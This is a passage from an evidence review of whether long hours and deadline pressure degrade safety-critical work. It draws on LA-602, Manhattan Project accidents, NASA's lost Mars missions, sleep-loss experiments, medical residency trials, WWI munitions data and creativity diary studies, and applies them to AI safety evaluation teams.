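Konopinski, Teller and C. Marvin set out the argument in report LA-602, which the Institute of Physics, Polish Academy of Sciences, dates to April 1946. They compared how fast hot air gains energy from reactions between nitrogen nuclei with how fast it loses energy. The loss comes mainly from radiation given off by the air's electrons, which escapes through the transparent air around it. The fire can spread only if the hot air gains energy faster than it loses it.

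Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react at such temperatures, so the three physicists deliberately chose dangerous values for whatever they didn't know. Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their finding that, even then, energy losses "always overcompensate the gains". The margin of safety shrank as the air got hotter, but reaching dangerous temperatures would have required bombs far larger than any then under consideration.

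The report is more cautious than Bethe remembered. It concludes that a spreading reaction is unreasonable to expect, but it also describes the argument as complex and lacking a satisfactory experimental basis, and recommends further work.

This is good evidence for the advocates of intensity. A laboratory working 72-hour weeks assigned a capable theorist to study a remote but terrible danger, and he got the right answer. But his question was well defined, and he could use physics to put a limit on the answer without testing it. Evaluators of AI models rarely have either advantage. LA-602 also appeared nine months after the Trinity test, so the people who approved the test must have relied on earlier calculations.

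### Accidents during and after the war

The project's record with more ordinary dangers was worse. When Groves decided to use thermal diffusion, he wanted a full-sized plant in 90 days. The contractor said that was impossible, and Groves reportedly responded by cutting the deadline to 80. Y-12 National Security Complex's *Little known heroes of the nuclear age, part 2* (2014) says the builders took 76 days and repeats a claim that the plant shortened the war by three weeks.

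According to Y-12 National Security Complex (2013), officers told ten soldiers that the job was very dangerous, that the process was untried, and that the work would help win the war. Anyone who didn't want to volunteer could leave the room, but nobody did. The soldiers then went to the Philadelphia Navy Yard, where the Navy had a small experimental version of the plant.

On 2 September 1944, two chemists, Peter Bragg and Douglas Meigs, were trying to clear a blocked pipe system that held liquid uranium hexafluoride and high-pressure steam, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Douglas Paul Meigs*. The system exploded and killed them both. Arnold Kramish, a soldier, was burned so badly that a priest was called to give him the last rites. The toxic cloud reached sailors on a battleship less than 200 yards away, and nobody told them or the firemen what it was, according to the foundation's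 *The Dragon Bites Twice*.

The timing of the accident suggests haste but doesn't prove that a slower programme would have cleared the pipe safely. The men were handling an unfamiliar process within days of arriving, but a blocked pipe full of hot, corrosive liquid is dangerous at any speed. The harm from secrecy is clearer, because people who don't know what they have breathed can't ask for the right treatment. A mission can also strongly affect consent, as it did when all ten men accepted a serious danger after hearing very little about it.

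The better-known deaths of Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin are weaker evidence about wartime pressure, because their accidents happened after Japan announced its surrender. Both were criticality accidents, which are unintended nuclear chain reactions. Daghlian dropped a metal brick onto a plutonium core in August 1945, less than a week after the announcement. In May 1946, Slotin was using a screwdriver to hold apart two halves of a metal shell around the same core when the screwdriver slipped.

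No wartime deadline can explain either accident. Perhaps the scientists had kept risky habits they learned during the war, or perhaps skilled people become careless about any danger they handle often, whether or not they are in a hurry. Slotin's case favours the second explanation, since he had worked through nine months of peace and knew how his colleague had died. Either way, a company shouldn't assume that its staff will become careful again as soon as a crunch ends.

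Los Alamos had 24 fatal accidents between 1943 and September 1946, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Article on Deaths during the Manhattan Project*. They include construction, driving and horse-riding accidents and a child's drowning in a pond. The total is weak evidence of whether intensity made the place more dangerous. Judging that would require the death rate at a similar site that worked normal hours.

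### Rethinking after Germany's defeat

Many of the scientists had joined the project because they feared Germany would build a bomb first. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944, after he learned that Germany had given up the attempt. Robert Wilson and Richard Feynman stayed. When Germany surrendered in May 1945, the laboratory was under growing pressure to finish its designs, and both men later regretted that they hadn't stopped to reconsider then. Advocates of slack would expect this, since in their view people absorbed in reaching a goal fail to notice when the reason for it has gone.

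The Manhattan Project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago had done much of the early work on plutonium, and by 1945 most of its job was over. Its scientists used some of their spare time to discuss how the bomb would affect the world. A committee under the physicist James Franck finished a report on 11 June. The committee warned that other countries might have nuclear bombs within ten years and that America's crowded cities would make easy targets (Atomic Heritage Foundation). It also predicted an arms race and recommended international control of nuclear energy (Carnegie Endowment, 2005).

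The Chicago scientists had more time than those at Los Alamos, which may be why they thought again and the Los Alamos scientists didn't. The dates fit that explanation, but other explanations are possible. McGowan traces the report partly to the influence of the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who had already taken up the question. Franck had also let himself be recruited into Germany's poison gas programme in the First World War, which made him think harder about what scientists owe to society. And Arthur Compton, the Met Lab's director, allowed Franck to organise the study. A busy laboratory with the same people and permission might have written the same report.

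Some historians question the contrast. Eilbert's thesis on the scientists' movement examines how the Met Lab came to be seen as uniquely conducive to dissent, and treats the histories as stories that people constructed. *False Dissenters* (2001) argues that readers have exaggerated the dissent. On its account, the Franck Report and the petitions that the physicist Leo Szilard organised opposed using the bomb under certain conditions, not in all circumstances.

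Rotblat's case also fits poorly with the idea that intensity crowded out rethinking, because he reconsidered while working at the project's busiest laboratory. He later said that the most common reason his colleagues gave for staying was scientific curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Shorter hours wouldn't have removed that curiosity. The idea is plausible, but historians haven't established it.

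The Chicago scientists had spare time, but it didn't give them any power either, and the government ignored their report. A safety team with plenty of time to think could also be ignored if nobody has to answer its objections before a release.

### Three successes and three failures at NASA

In the 1990s NASA adopted a policy called "Faster, Better, Cheaper", which meant flying smaller spacecraft more often for less money. Mars Pathfinder, which landed a small rover on Mars in July 1997, was its great success. Then NASA lost Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999. In December it lost Mars Polar Lander and the two Deep Space 2 probes that travelled with it.

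NASA asked a team to compare these failures with three successful missions. The journalist Warwick reported that the team's leader, Tom Young, was a former executive of Lockheed Martin, which had built the lost orbiter and lander. The team still criticised the company, along with NASA and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the missions. The table gives the main differences the team described in NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000).

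| Mission | Result | Project manager | Margins | Launch date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars Global Surveyor | Success | Experienced | Adequate | Fixed |
| Mars Pathfinder | Success | Experienced | Adequate | Fixed |
| Deep Space 1 | Success | Inexperienced, with senior help | Inadequate at first | Moved back several months |
| Mars Climate Orbiter | Lost | Inexperienced | Inadequate | Fixed |
| Mars Polar Lander | Lost | Inexperienced | Inadequate | Fixed |
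| Deep Space 2 | Lost | Inexperienced | Inadequate | Fixed, on Polar Lander's rocket |

Engineers use "margin" to mean something close to slack, such as spare weight, money or time. Pathfinder cost about $200 million to develop. Climate Orbiter and Polar Lander together cost about $190 million, although the two spacecraft had roughly three times as much science. The assessment team judged that the pair's budget was at least 30% too small.

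A Mars launch is hard to postpone, because the planets line up for about a month every 26 months. The rocket fixed the weight of the spacecraft, and the instruments fixed what it had to do. The team reasoned that, with the cost also fixed, only the margins and the risk could change. Once the margins were used up, every new problem added to the risk.

### How the two Mars spacecraft were lost

Climate Orbiter failed because Lockheed Martin supplied navigation data in English units when the navigators expected metric ones, and the spacecraft flew into the Martian atmosphere. The mistake was simple, and the navigators had months to catch it. They noticed during the flight that the path looked wrong, but they were understaffed and undertrained, and didn't find out why. They also missed a chance to make a final course correction because nobody had prepared for it properly.

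Polar Lander probably crashed because the jolt of its legs unfolding made the sensors in them falsely signal a landing, and the software switched off the engines while the lander was still in the air. An earlier test should have revealed the problem, but engineers had wired the sensors wrongly for it and never repeated it with the right wiring. The lander sent no data during its descent, so this is only the most probable cause.

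JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander and Deep Space* (2000), from a second inquiry led by the JPL engineer John Casani, found that much of Lockheed Martin's development staff had worked 60 hours a week for extended periods, and that a few had worked 80. The Los Angeles Times' *String of Missteps Doomed Orbiter; JPL Found at Fault* reported that engineers and technicians had to work 70 hours a week or more.

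Casani's board found other problems besides the hours. Many important technical areas had only one person working on them, with nobody to review that person's work. JPL had about ten people overseeing the whole project. Reviewers raised many of the right concerns, but the project usually accepted the contractor's answers without asking an independent expert to check them. The board concluded that these conditions had damaged communication between groups and left people too little time to think about the unintended effects of their daily decisions.

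One episode suggests that more attention wouldn't have been enough. After losing Climate Orbiter, JPL gathered more than 50 senior experts to look for anything that could destroy Polar Lander. Before the landing, they identified a false touchdown signal as a possible danger, but they accepted Lockheed Martin's description of how it had designed and tested the software in place of a test. The software didn't work as described.

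The board recommended that nobody work alone on anything important, because colleagues are "the first and best line of defense against errors". It also recommended that staff work more than 60 hours a week for longer than eight weeks only with senior managers' approval. It gave technical performance and hardware safety as reasons, as well as staff welfare.

### Whether the overtime caused the failures

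The comparison with Pathfinder can't isolate the effect of overtime, because the assessment doesn't compare the two teams' working hours. Pathfinder's staff may have worked just as hard. They had an experienced manager, more money for each spacecraft and better testing, any of which might explain their success.

Overtime may also have been a symptom of tight budgets and fixed launch dates, since a project with both will have too few people, and those people will work late. If managers had sent everyone home after 40 hours and changed nothing else, staff who had been working 60 hours would have worked a third fewer hours, and the project might have skipped even more tests. A limit on hours would have helped only if NASA had also hired more people, asked for less science or waited for the next launch window.

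Deep Space 1 began with an inexperienced manager and inadequate margins, like the missions that failed. But it wasn't going to Mars, so its managers could delay the launch by several months. They also dropped some of its requirements and got help from senior staff, and the mission succeeded. This is only one mission, and the delay was one of several changes, but it is the closest thing in the group to a test of moving the deadline. The assessment team advised "If not ready—do not launch", even though missing a Mars launch means waiting more than two years, a delay few AI releases would face.

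### What case histories can prove

Konopinski's work shows that people in a crash programme can assess a catastrophic risk carefully. Polar Lander shows that very long hours don't guarantee that a team will finish its essential tests. Neither case establishes how common these outcomes are, and the Manhattan Project is also subject to survivorship bias, since people chose it as an example because it worked.

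Accident reports have the opposite bias, because investigators mostly study failures. Finding heavy overtime in nine out of ten lost spacecraft would not show that overtime contributed to the losses if nine out of ten successful spacecraft had involved as much. The Mars assessment was better than most because it included successes, but six missions are too few to separate the effects of money, experience, testing and hours. Climate Orbiter and Polar Lander also shared a budget and a development manager, so they hardly count as independent cases.

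Investigators also know the outcome, which makes the fatal mistake look more obvious than it was. Warnings from before the failure are more convincing because hindsight couldn't have influenced them. A few days before Climate Orbiter disappeared, NASA auditors told JPL that rushing to meet milestones could lead engineers to make decisions to protect the schedule rather than to reduce risk, according to the Los Angeles Times.

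Casani's board thought that many of the projects' choices had been reasonable, and it warned NASA against rejecting every cheap or fast method they had used. Its report is most useful for showing how an error can survive when an engineer has no colleague to check the work, a test is badly wired, and a reviewer accepts a description. The records show who worked 60-hour weeks and which test nobody repeated, but not whether a rested engineer would have repeated it. To find out whether tired people miss more than rested ones, researchers have to give both groups the same task and count the mistakes.

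## Experiments on sleep loss and long shifts

In a 1971 study, interns (doctors in their first year of training) read electrocardiograms, the traces of a patient's heartbeat. They made almost twice as many errors after a shift of 24 hours or more as after a night's sleep, according to *Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors* (Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues, 2004). Reading a trace for an abnormal beat is a lot like reading a transcript for a suspicious step, so an evaluator who has been up all night would probably make more errors too.

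Few people in AI companies often work through the night, though, and reading traces is only one kind of thinking. How much fatigue matters depends on how much sleep people lose and what they have to do afterwards.

### After a night without sleep

Researchers often measure alertness with a ten-minute test in which a person watches a blank screen and presses a button whenever a symbol appears. Any response slower than half a second counts as a lapse. This kind of simple attention seems to suffer most from a sleepless night. *Quantifying Cognitive Impairment After Sleep Deprivation at Different Times of Day* used short smartphone tests to compare several mental abilities before and after a night awake, and found the largest effect on simple attention.

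Reasoning holds up better than attention. *Temporary amnesia from sleep loss*, a review, describes the effects on logical reasoning and complex decisions as typically minimal. In *Acute sleep deprivation disrupts emotion, cognition, inflammation, and cortisol*, volunteers' average reaction time rose from 286 to 316 milliseconds after a night awake, but they got about as many answers right as before on tests of memory and spatial judgement. They had already taken the tests once when rested, so practice may have hidden some of the decline. They also had no more lapses of attention than before, so even that effect doesn't appear in every experiment.

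If the usual pattern holds outside the laboratory, a tired evaluator could still follow an argument about a suspicious line, but would be more likely to miss that line when reading the transcript.

Learning from results is a partial exception to the good news about reasoning. In one common test, players draw cards from several decks and have to work out from their wins and losses which decks pay best. Sleep-deprived players learn this less well than rested ones. The *Temporary amnesia* review compares them to people with amnesia, who also have trouble connecting a choice with its result. *Sleep deprivation alters utilization of negative feedback in risky decision-making* found that sleep-deprived people were worse at handling negative feedback in particular. That would be a serious weakness in a team that has decided a model is safe and then gets a worrying test result.

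In *Human risk taking and metabolic state*, by contrast, volunteers took no more risks after a night awake, and their choices became only slightly more random. *Sleep restriction increases reward sensitivity during sequential updating* acknowledges that researchers know relatively little about how weeks of short sleep affect the way people revise their beliefs as evidence arrives. The claim that tired people cling to bad plans is plausible and has some support, but the evidence that their attention slips is much stronger.

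### Programmers who stayed up all night

Most of these tests are far simpler than a safety team's work. *Need for Sleep* (Fucci, Scanniello and colleagues, 2018) used a more realistic task. The researchers asked 45 final-year computer science students at an Italian university to write a program that translates English into Pig Latin, a children's word game. The night before, 23 of the students stayed up and 22 slept normally. They all started at nine in the morning and had 90 minutes, and the researchers then ran their programs against 13 hidden checks.

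The rested students' programs passed an average of 29% of the checks, or nearly four, while the sleepless students' passed about 15%, or about two. The sleepless students also did less work in the programming software and stuck less closely to the method they had learned, but neither difference met the strict standard the researchers had set for ruling out chance.

The students chose whether to stay up, because university rules and the law prevented the researchers from making anyone do it. The two groups had similar grades and experience, but students who volunteer for a sleepless night may differ from the rest in other ways. The students also knew which group they were in, and those who stayed up may have expected to do badly. On the button-pressing test, eight of the 23 who stayed up did not show the consistent decline the researchers expected. Leaving those eight out barely changed the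 result.

The rested students were beginners, and they failed most of the checks too. Sleep loss might hurt experienced engineers less, because they can do more of the work from habit. The study is still a useful warning about code that safety teams write in a hurry, such as the automatic scoring for a training environment. A tired programmer may not realise that the scoring fails on half the cases it should handle.

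### Short nights and 70-hour weeks

A 70-hour working week differs from total sleep deprivation because it leaves time for a full night's sleep. Someone who sleeps eight hours a night would still have 42 of the week's 168 hours left, or six a day. With the same amount of sleep, a 90-hour week leaves about three hours a day for eating, travelling and everything else, and most people would probably sleep less to fit in the work.

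*Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts* (Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues, 2020) reports the work and sleep hours of residents, doctors in specialist training, in children's intensive care units. On a schedule with long shifts, the residents worked an average of 68 hours a week and slept 49. That is an average of seven hours of sleep a night, but in a quarter of all 24-hour periods they slept for less than four hours. An AI researcher who works 68 hours a week might sleep much better than the residents did if the work is spread over regular 11-hour days, but might not if it is done in two all-night pushes.

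Moderate sleep loss can do harm if it goes on long enough. *Changes in sleep architecture during recurrent cycles of sleep restriction* describes an experiment in which Van Dongen and colleagues limited volunteers to four or six hours in bed for 14 nights. According to *Divergent disruption of brain networks following total and chronic sleep loss*, the effects accumulated until people's thinking, especially their attention and working memory, was almost as impaired as after total sleep loss. So a crunch of several weeks could cause impairment that a single late night does not.

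Sleep loss can appear to have much smaller effects outside the laboratory. Fucci and colleagues describe a study by Althoff and others, who compared the sleep records of more than 31,000 Microsoft users with how fast they typed and clicked in the Bing search engine. People were at most 4% slower after a night of less than six hours, but after two such nights in a row, their performance took up to six days to recover. The study was observational, so whatever kept people awake may also have slowed them down.

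Wüst and colleagues describe the evidence on one short night as mixed, but after pooling earlier experiments for the *34th Annual Meeting of the Society for Light Treatment and Biological Rhythms*, they concluded that alertness drops. The meta-analyses in *Sleep Deprivation and Memory* exclude experiments on short nights because their effects may differ from those of no sleep at all.

A surge followed by proper rest should do less damage than a long crunch, and experiments on recovery broadly support this. In *Short sleep recovery partially restores decision-making alterations induced by total sleep deprivation*, researchers kept 40 people awake for 40 hours, then gave them three hours in bed the next night and eight the night after. After the three-hour night they reacted as quickly as they had when rested but still made more errors, so someone who feels sharp after a nap may still be more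 prone to mistakes. They were back to normal after the eight-hour night.

Recovery from a week of short nights looks slower. *Dynamics of recovery sleep from chronic sleep restriction* describes an experiment by Banks and colleagues, who gave people four hours in bed for five nights and then one recovery night of up to ten hours. Those who slept longer on the recovery night found it easier to stay awake and did mental work faster, but their attention and sleepiness didn't improve in the same way.

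Asking people how tired they are may not show managers whose performance has suffered. In one trial, emergency doctors took tests of mental performance after 14-hour and 24-hour shifts, and their results had no significant correlation with how tired they said they were (Daitch, Poran and Leibovici, 2025, *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency*). People also differ a great deal in how badly short sleep affects them. Sletten, Segal and colleagues (2015) found this in *Inter-Individual Differences in Neurobehavioural Impairment following Sleep Restriction* when they gave 43 young adults five hours in bed one night and three the next. Some members of a safety team can probably work through a crunch without harm, but they may not be the ones who are sure they can.

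Fewer studies look at weekly work hours than at sleep. *Burnout and fatigue amongst internal medicine residents* cites one that followed more than 4,800 residents over eight years. The residents reported more medical errors when they worked over 48 hours a week, and the risk was about twice as high when they worked over 60. A doctor who works 65 hours has about 44% more time to make mistakes than one who works 45, which isn't enough to explain a doubling. But the doctors reported their own errors, and the longest weeks may also have had the most or sickest patients.

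### Four trials of doctors' hours

Researchers have to assign hours at random to separate the effects of long hours from the effects of everything that comes with them. They have done this with doctors in training, whose mistakes can kill patients. These trials are the closest thing to a test of limiting hours on an AI safety team.

Landrigan and colleagues ran the first of these experiments in two intensive care units at a Boston hospital and published it in 2004. Under the traditional schedule, three interns in each unit worked 77 to 81 scheduled hours a week, with shifts of up to 34 hours. Under the new schedule, four interns worked 60 to 63 hours, with shifts of up to about 16 hours. Each intern spent three weeks on each schedule. Physicians followed the interns day and night to record errors, and two other physicians classified the errors without knowing which schedule the intern had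 been on.

The interns made 36% more serious errors under the traditional schedule. They also made 5.6 times as many serious diagnostic errors, but that ratio is based on only 24 errors under the traditional schedule and three under the other. Nurses, pharmacists and senior doctors caught many of the mistakes, and the units' overall rate of preventable injuries was the same under both schedules. The trial was too small to determine whether patients were safer under one schedule than the other. The observers also knew which schedule they were watching, although they agreed well when two of them watched the same intern.

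Even the better schedule involved about 60 hours a week, the number Sergey Brin recommended to Google's AI staff. So the trial is evidence against working 80 hours in very long shifts, but it doesn't show whether 40 hours would be safer than 60.

Two much larger trials did not find that longer shifts harmed patients. *National Cluster-Randomized Trial of Duty-Hour Flexibility in Surgical Training* (Bilimoria and colleagues, 2016) reports the FIRST trial, which randomly assigned 117 American surgery programmes either to keep the existing limits on hours or to follow looser rules. It was a noninferiority trial, designed to show that patients under the looser rules were not worse off by more than a small margin. Across 138,691 patients, those under the looser rules did no worse, according to HealthDay (2016). Daitch and colleagues note, however, that the looser rules left residents less satisfied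 with their time for rest.

The other trial, iCOMPARE, did something similar with 63 internal medicine programmes. Its researchers compared deaths within 30 days among older patients, as planned in *Development of the individualised Comparative Effectiveness of Models Optimizing Patient Safety*, and found that the rules made no difference.

These two trials compared rules on shift length, not tired doctors with rested ones, so they don't show that tiredness is harmless. In iCOMPARE, Basner and colleagues measured the interns' sleep and found that those who could work longer shifts were no more short of sleep, and no less alert, than those who couldn't. Because both groups slept equally well, the trial can't show what lack of sleep does. It does show that a programme can allow long shifts without exhausting its staff, which supports the advocates of intensity on a narrower point.

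Deaths are also a crude measure, because hospitals have many ways to catch an intern's mistake before it kills anyone, and many patients die however well their doctors perform. The opposite objection applies to the Boston trial, because most of the errors it counted did no detectable harm. *Delinking resident duty hours from patient safety* argues that researchers should separate potential errors from actual harm.

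The regulator of American medical training found the results of the FIRST trial persuasive. In 2011 it had barred first-year residents from working more than 16 hours at a stretch, and in 2017 it allowed them to work shifts of 24 to 28 hours again.

### Why shorter shifts made things worse

Several of the Boston researchers ran the fourth trial, ROSTERS, in six children's intensive care units, and Landrigan and colleagues published it in 2020. Each unit spent eight months on a schedule with shifts of 24 hours or more and eight months on one with shifts of 16 hours or less, in random order. The researchers expected shorter shifts to reduce errors again, but they found that errors rose by 53% after adjusting for differences between units and periods.

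| | Boston trial (2004) | ROSTERS (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Two adult units in one hospital | Six children's units in different hospitals |
| Weekly hours, long shifts to short | 77–81 to 60–63 (scheduled) | 68.4 to 61.9 (worked) |
| Extra sleep with short shifts | Nearly an hour a day | About half an hour a day |
| Staffing with short shifts | A fourth intern joined the usual three | Patients per doctor rose from 6.7 to 8.8 |
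| Serious errors per 1,000 patient-days, long shifts to short | 136.0 to 100.1 | 79.0 to 97.1 |

Fatigue can't explain the increase, since the ROSTERS doctors slept more and did better on tests of alertness when they worked shorter shifts. The most likely explanation is that they had too much to do. In Boston, three interns each worked about 79 hours a week on the long shifts and four each worked about 62 on the shorter ones, so total intern hours rose slightly, from 237 to 248 a week. In ROSTERS, nobody made up the lost hours, so each doctor had about 30% more patients.

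The effect of shorter shifts varied widely between hospitals. Doctors made more errors in three units and far fewer in one, with no clear change in two. The three that got worse had the highest workloads beforehand, and the one that improved had the lowest. According to Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Randomized trial of shorter work shifts traces error rates*, Charles Czeisler, a sleep researcher who worked on both trials, said that doctors in one unit started with four or five patients each and those in another with ten. He thought that adding 25% to a load of ten brings a unit to "a breaking point".

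When the researchers adjusted for workload, the result reversed, and shorter shifts were associated with 46% fewer errors. But the estimate depended on how they made the adjustment. When they sorted the doctors into four groups by workload, it became 26% fewer errors, and with three groups it became 32% more. They hadn't designed the trial to test workload, and they describe this part of the analysis as exploratory.

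Handovers are the other possible explanation for the rise in errors. When shifts are shorter, doctors pass patients to colleagues more often, and details get lost. In Boston, interns on night duty often didn't know the history of patients whom the day intern had admitted. But errors fell in Boston anyway, and in ROSTERS handovers increased in all six units while errors rose in only three. Bad handovers may have contributed in some places, but workload fits the results better.

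Subtracting the residents' errors from each unit's total shows that errors involving only other staff also rose, from about 53 to about 84 per 1,000 patient-days. Residents' sleep can't directly cause a nurse's mistake, but overworked residents may have disrupted other staff's work. Alternatively, the observers, who knew which schedule was running, may have recorded more errors during those months. In the Boston trial, errors that didn't involve interns hardly changed.

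Pooling more studies hasn't settled the matter. Daitch and colleagues reviewed 108 studies of shorter shifts, only eight of them randomised trials. Across all the studies, shorter shifts were associated with fewer deaths. But many of the studies compared hospitals before and after a rule change, while medicine was improving anyway. When the reviewers left out studies that lasted more than five years, the benefit disappeared for non-surgical patients. The randomised trials found 2% more deaths with shorter shifts, with a margin of error from no difference to 5% more. The reviewers rated seven of the eight trials at high risk of bias.

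### What carries over to AI safety work

No trial has tested AI safety staff, so applying these results to them requires judging how similar the work is. The most similar work is pre-release evaluation, where people read large amounts of material looking for something wrong. For the imagined evaluation team with 20 hazards to catch, a 36% rise in misses, as in Boston, would cut the chance of catching them all from 82% to 76%. The rise among the electrocardiogram readers was larger, close to the doubling imagined for that team. Both figures come from people who had worked through the night, so they apply better to an all-nighter before a launch than to a month of 60-hour weeks.

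ROSTERS is just as relevant to evaluators. A company that sends its safety team home at six without shortening the list of tests would be repeating the experiment, because its evaluators would be rested but would have to read each transcript faster. Handovers are easier for evaluators than for doctors, since a patient's condition changes overnight while a transcript stays the same and a colleague can reread it from the beginning, although a vague feeling that something was odd is harder to pass on.

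Where automatic detectors do the monitoring, people only have to judge the alerts, sometimes just after a pager has woken them, so the button-pressing test resembles their job less than it might seem. Landrigan and colleagues point out that people are more prone to err just after waking, and that this is worse after deeper sleep. A responder who is short of sleep would sleep more deeply, which strengthens the case for OpenAI's rule of pausing by default.

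The experiments on feedback matter most here because sign-off depends on taking bad news seriously. Their findings are also the least consistent, and players in the card game learn the result of a choice within seconds, whereas the consequences of a sign-off may take months to appear.

The evidence is thinnest for open-ended research. Laboratory tests of reasoning last minutes, so their reassuring results are little help in predicting whether a tired researcher will notice, in the third month of a project, that the whole approach is mistaken. Finding out would require a study that follows people through months of ordinary work.

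## What hours, deadlines and races do to work in the field

Several researchers have followed people through weeks or years of real work in shell factories, company project teams, a drug regulator and biology laboratories, but none studied AI safety staff. They couldn't assign anyone's hours or deadlines, which makes their results more realistic than those of a laboratory test but harder to interpret.

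### Shell factories in the First World War

When war began in 1914, the British government suspended its limits on working hours in factories that made war material. Men commonly worked 70 to 90 hours a week, and a few worked more than 100. In 1915 the Ministry of Munitions appointed a committee to advise on fatigue and hours, and the committee's investigators copied workers' hours and output from the factories' wage records. Pencavel (2014) reanalysed these figures with modern statistical methods in *The Productivity of Working Hours*.

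His main data are 122 weekly records, mostly from 1916, for four groups of workers at a large factory in the English Midlands. The largest group was about 100 women who shaped the metal bodies of shell fuses. Working weeks ranged from 24 to 72.5 hours. Most workers were paid by the piece, so the factory had good reason to count their output. The workers didn't know anyone would study them.

Output rose in proportion to hours up to 49 hours a week, and each hour after that added less. On Pencavel's curve, the 56th hour added about half as much as an hour below 49, the 60th about a fifth, and the 63rd nothing. Output then fell, so people made about as much in 70 hours as in 56. But Pencavel had data on few weeks that long, and he prefers the more cautious conclusion that output barely responds to hours above 60.

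Losing the day off explains part of this. In weeks without a free Sunday, workers produced about 10% less than in equally long weeks that included one. When Pencavel accounted for Sunday work separately, output peaked at 68 hours instead of 63. Pencavel (2016) later argued in *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours* that a long week also harms work the following week, because people start it before they have recovered.

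The threshold varied. Pencavel also examined 43 women in two other workshops, whose job was reputed to be the hardest in shell-making. Their output rose in proportion to their hours up to 63 a week, the most any of them worked. But more than half worked 45 hours or less, and all had a day off.

Nobody assigned the hours at random, so something else may explain part of the pattern. A week might be long because the army wanted shells, or short because of a holiday, illness or a shortage of metal, and any of these could affect output directly. Pencavel gives two reasons the records may understate the harm from long hours. People who fell ill from overwork dropped out of the records, and people trying to win a war may have pushed through tiredness that would have slowed them in peacetime.

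The peak of 63 hours is close to the 60 that Sergey Brin recommended to Google's AI staff. Brin's number is about right if a manager wants the most output from each person and writing code is like making fuses. But the last few of those hours add very little output, and the records don't measure the quality of what people made.

### Accidents and mistakes

H. M. Vernon, the physiologist who collected the Midlands data, also looked for evidence on the quality of work. In *Industrial Fatigue and Efficiency* (1921), he repeated a common claim that workers spoil as much in the last hour or two of a long day as in all the hours before, but wrote that he had never seen accurate statistics on it. The nearest he could find was a study of four typesetters. Between the second and last hours of the morning, their output fell by 17% and their errors nearly tripled. They made the fewest errors of the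 day after a two-hour dinner break, and then the errors climbed again.

Four people are too few to establish a rate, and these four worked only seven hours a day. Still, they show how output can seem acceptable while mistakes rise sharply. For an evaluator reading transcripts late in the day, missing three times as many suspicious lines would do more harm than reading 17% fewer transcripts, because finding those lines is much of the reason for reading.

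During the war Vernon also studied about 50,000 accidents at four factories with more than 15,000 workers. *Why Accidents Occur*, a July 1918 article in the New Zealand newspaper the Press, summarised his report. He believed that fatigue had little to do with men's accidents and that it mattered more for women on 12-hour days, who would need a nine-hour day to be as free of fatigue as the men. But even the women had fewer accidents towards the end of the day, apparently because they were tired and worked more slowly.

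Speed worried him more. He estimated that working 10% faster could raise accidents by 50% to 100% in most factories, because people hurrying to change parts and tools knocked their hands against the cutting edges. Slips of the hand differ from errors of judgement, but the estimate fits the ROSTERS trial, in which rested doctors with more patients made more mistakes.

Long hours did seem to make people ill. At one government ordnance factory, men lost 7% of their working time to sickness when they worked 63.5 hours a week and 4% when they worked 54, though Vernon warned that many other things affect sickness. Pencavel cites a study of over 10,000 American workers between 1987 and 2000, in which those who worked at least 60 hours a week had a 23% higher rate of injury than others, after adjusting for several other differences. Vernon found that pace mattered more than hours for accidents, but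 his figures don't show that long hours are safe.

### Time pressure and new ideas

Fuse-making rewards steady effort, but safety researchers also need ideas. *Creativity Under the Gun* (Amabile, Hadley and Kramer, 2002) describes a study of 177 people on 22 project teams at seven American companies. Senior managers had chosen the projects because they needed creativity. At the end of each working day throughout the project, team members filled in a short online form, rating the day's time pressure from one to seven and describing one event that stood out. The researchers collected more than 9,000 entries and checked each description for signs of creative thinking, which they defined broadly to include brainstorming, learning something and concentrating hard.

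On days when people rated the pressure seven, they were 45% less likely to think creatively than on other days. They also thought less creatively for two days after a high-pressure day, and those who felt more pressure in a project's first week thought less creatively throughout its first half. Yet they generally believed that they had been more creative when pressure was high.

People did sometimes think creatively under very high time pressure, and on those days they tended to feel that they were "on a mission". The researchers found this by sorting days by whether time pressure was very high or very low and whether people had thought creatively, then reading 100 entries from each of the four groups. Goforth's *Time Pressure at Work* quotes Amabile as saying that these people were working towards a truly urgent deadline on an important project and were protected "from all other demands".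 More often, people under pressure were on what she called a treadmill, rushing between unrelated demands and getting nowhere on the most important work.

The diaries show how much depended on protection from interruption. One person felt very creative after working with a colleague in a room away from the telephones. Another was concentrating on a software fault when three calls came in a row, nearly threw the phone across the room, and found the fault once it stopped ringing. In 1918, Vernon had suggested earplugs and partitions between the machines to give factory workers similar protection, though he admitted that they might not stand the monotony.

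This is good support for the advocates of intensity, since people who shared a mission seemed to think better under pressure, but they had to accept the reason for the hurry. In Quartz's *Arbitrary deadlines are the enemy of creativity, according to Harvard research*, Amabile gave examples of such reasons, including a competitor about to launch a very similar product and a customer or society in desperate need. Many people at AI companies would say that both apply to them.

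But an important purpose isn't enough, as the opening case in Amabile and colleagues' paper shows. Maria, a software developer, belonged to a team building a system that would give health workers vital information about elderly and severely disabled patients. A mistake could have killed someone. The contract was based on a severe underestimate of the work, but managers insisted on the original date. The team leader extended the core hours to run from 8 a.m. to 7 p.m. and told people not to make social plans for the next three weekends. One of Maria's colleagues called the project "a death march". One morning Maria listed what she thought had to be done that day, and by evening she had finished at most a fifth of it.

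Maria's team had a mission, but its deadline came from a bad estimate. By contrast, the engineers who improvised an air filter for Apollo 13 in 1970 had a deadline set by the carbon dioxide building up in the cabin, and virtually everyone at mission control dropped other work to help. A safety team may agree that a model needs testing before release and still see the release date as more like Maria's deadline, particularly if the company could move the date.

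The diary study has several weaknesses. The busiest days often come near the end of a project, when people may need fewer new ideas, and Amabile and colleagues say that establishing cause and effect will take more research. Each entry also covered only one event, so someone who had a good idea on a frantic day but wrote about a row with a colleague would have counted as uncreative.

The exception is less certain than the general effect. The researchers found it by looking for what days on which people had ideas had in common, so they can't say how often a protected team with a mission will have ideas. Their closing advice, quoted in Rivero's *Creativity and Time Pressure* (2014), is to reduce the pressure if possible, and to rely on a sense of mission and protected hours only if it isn't.

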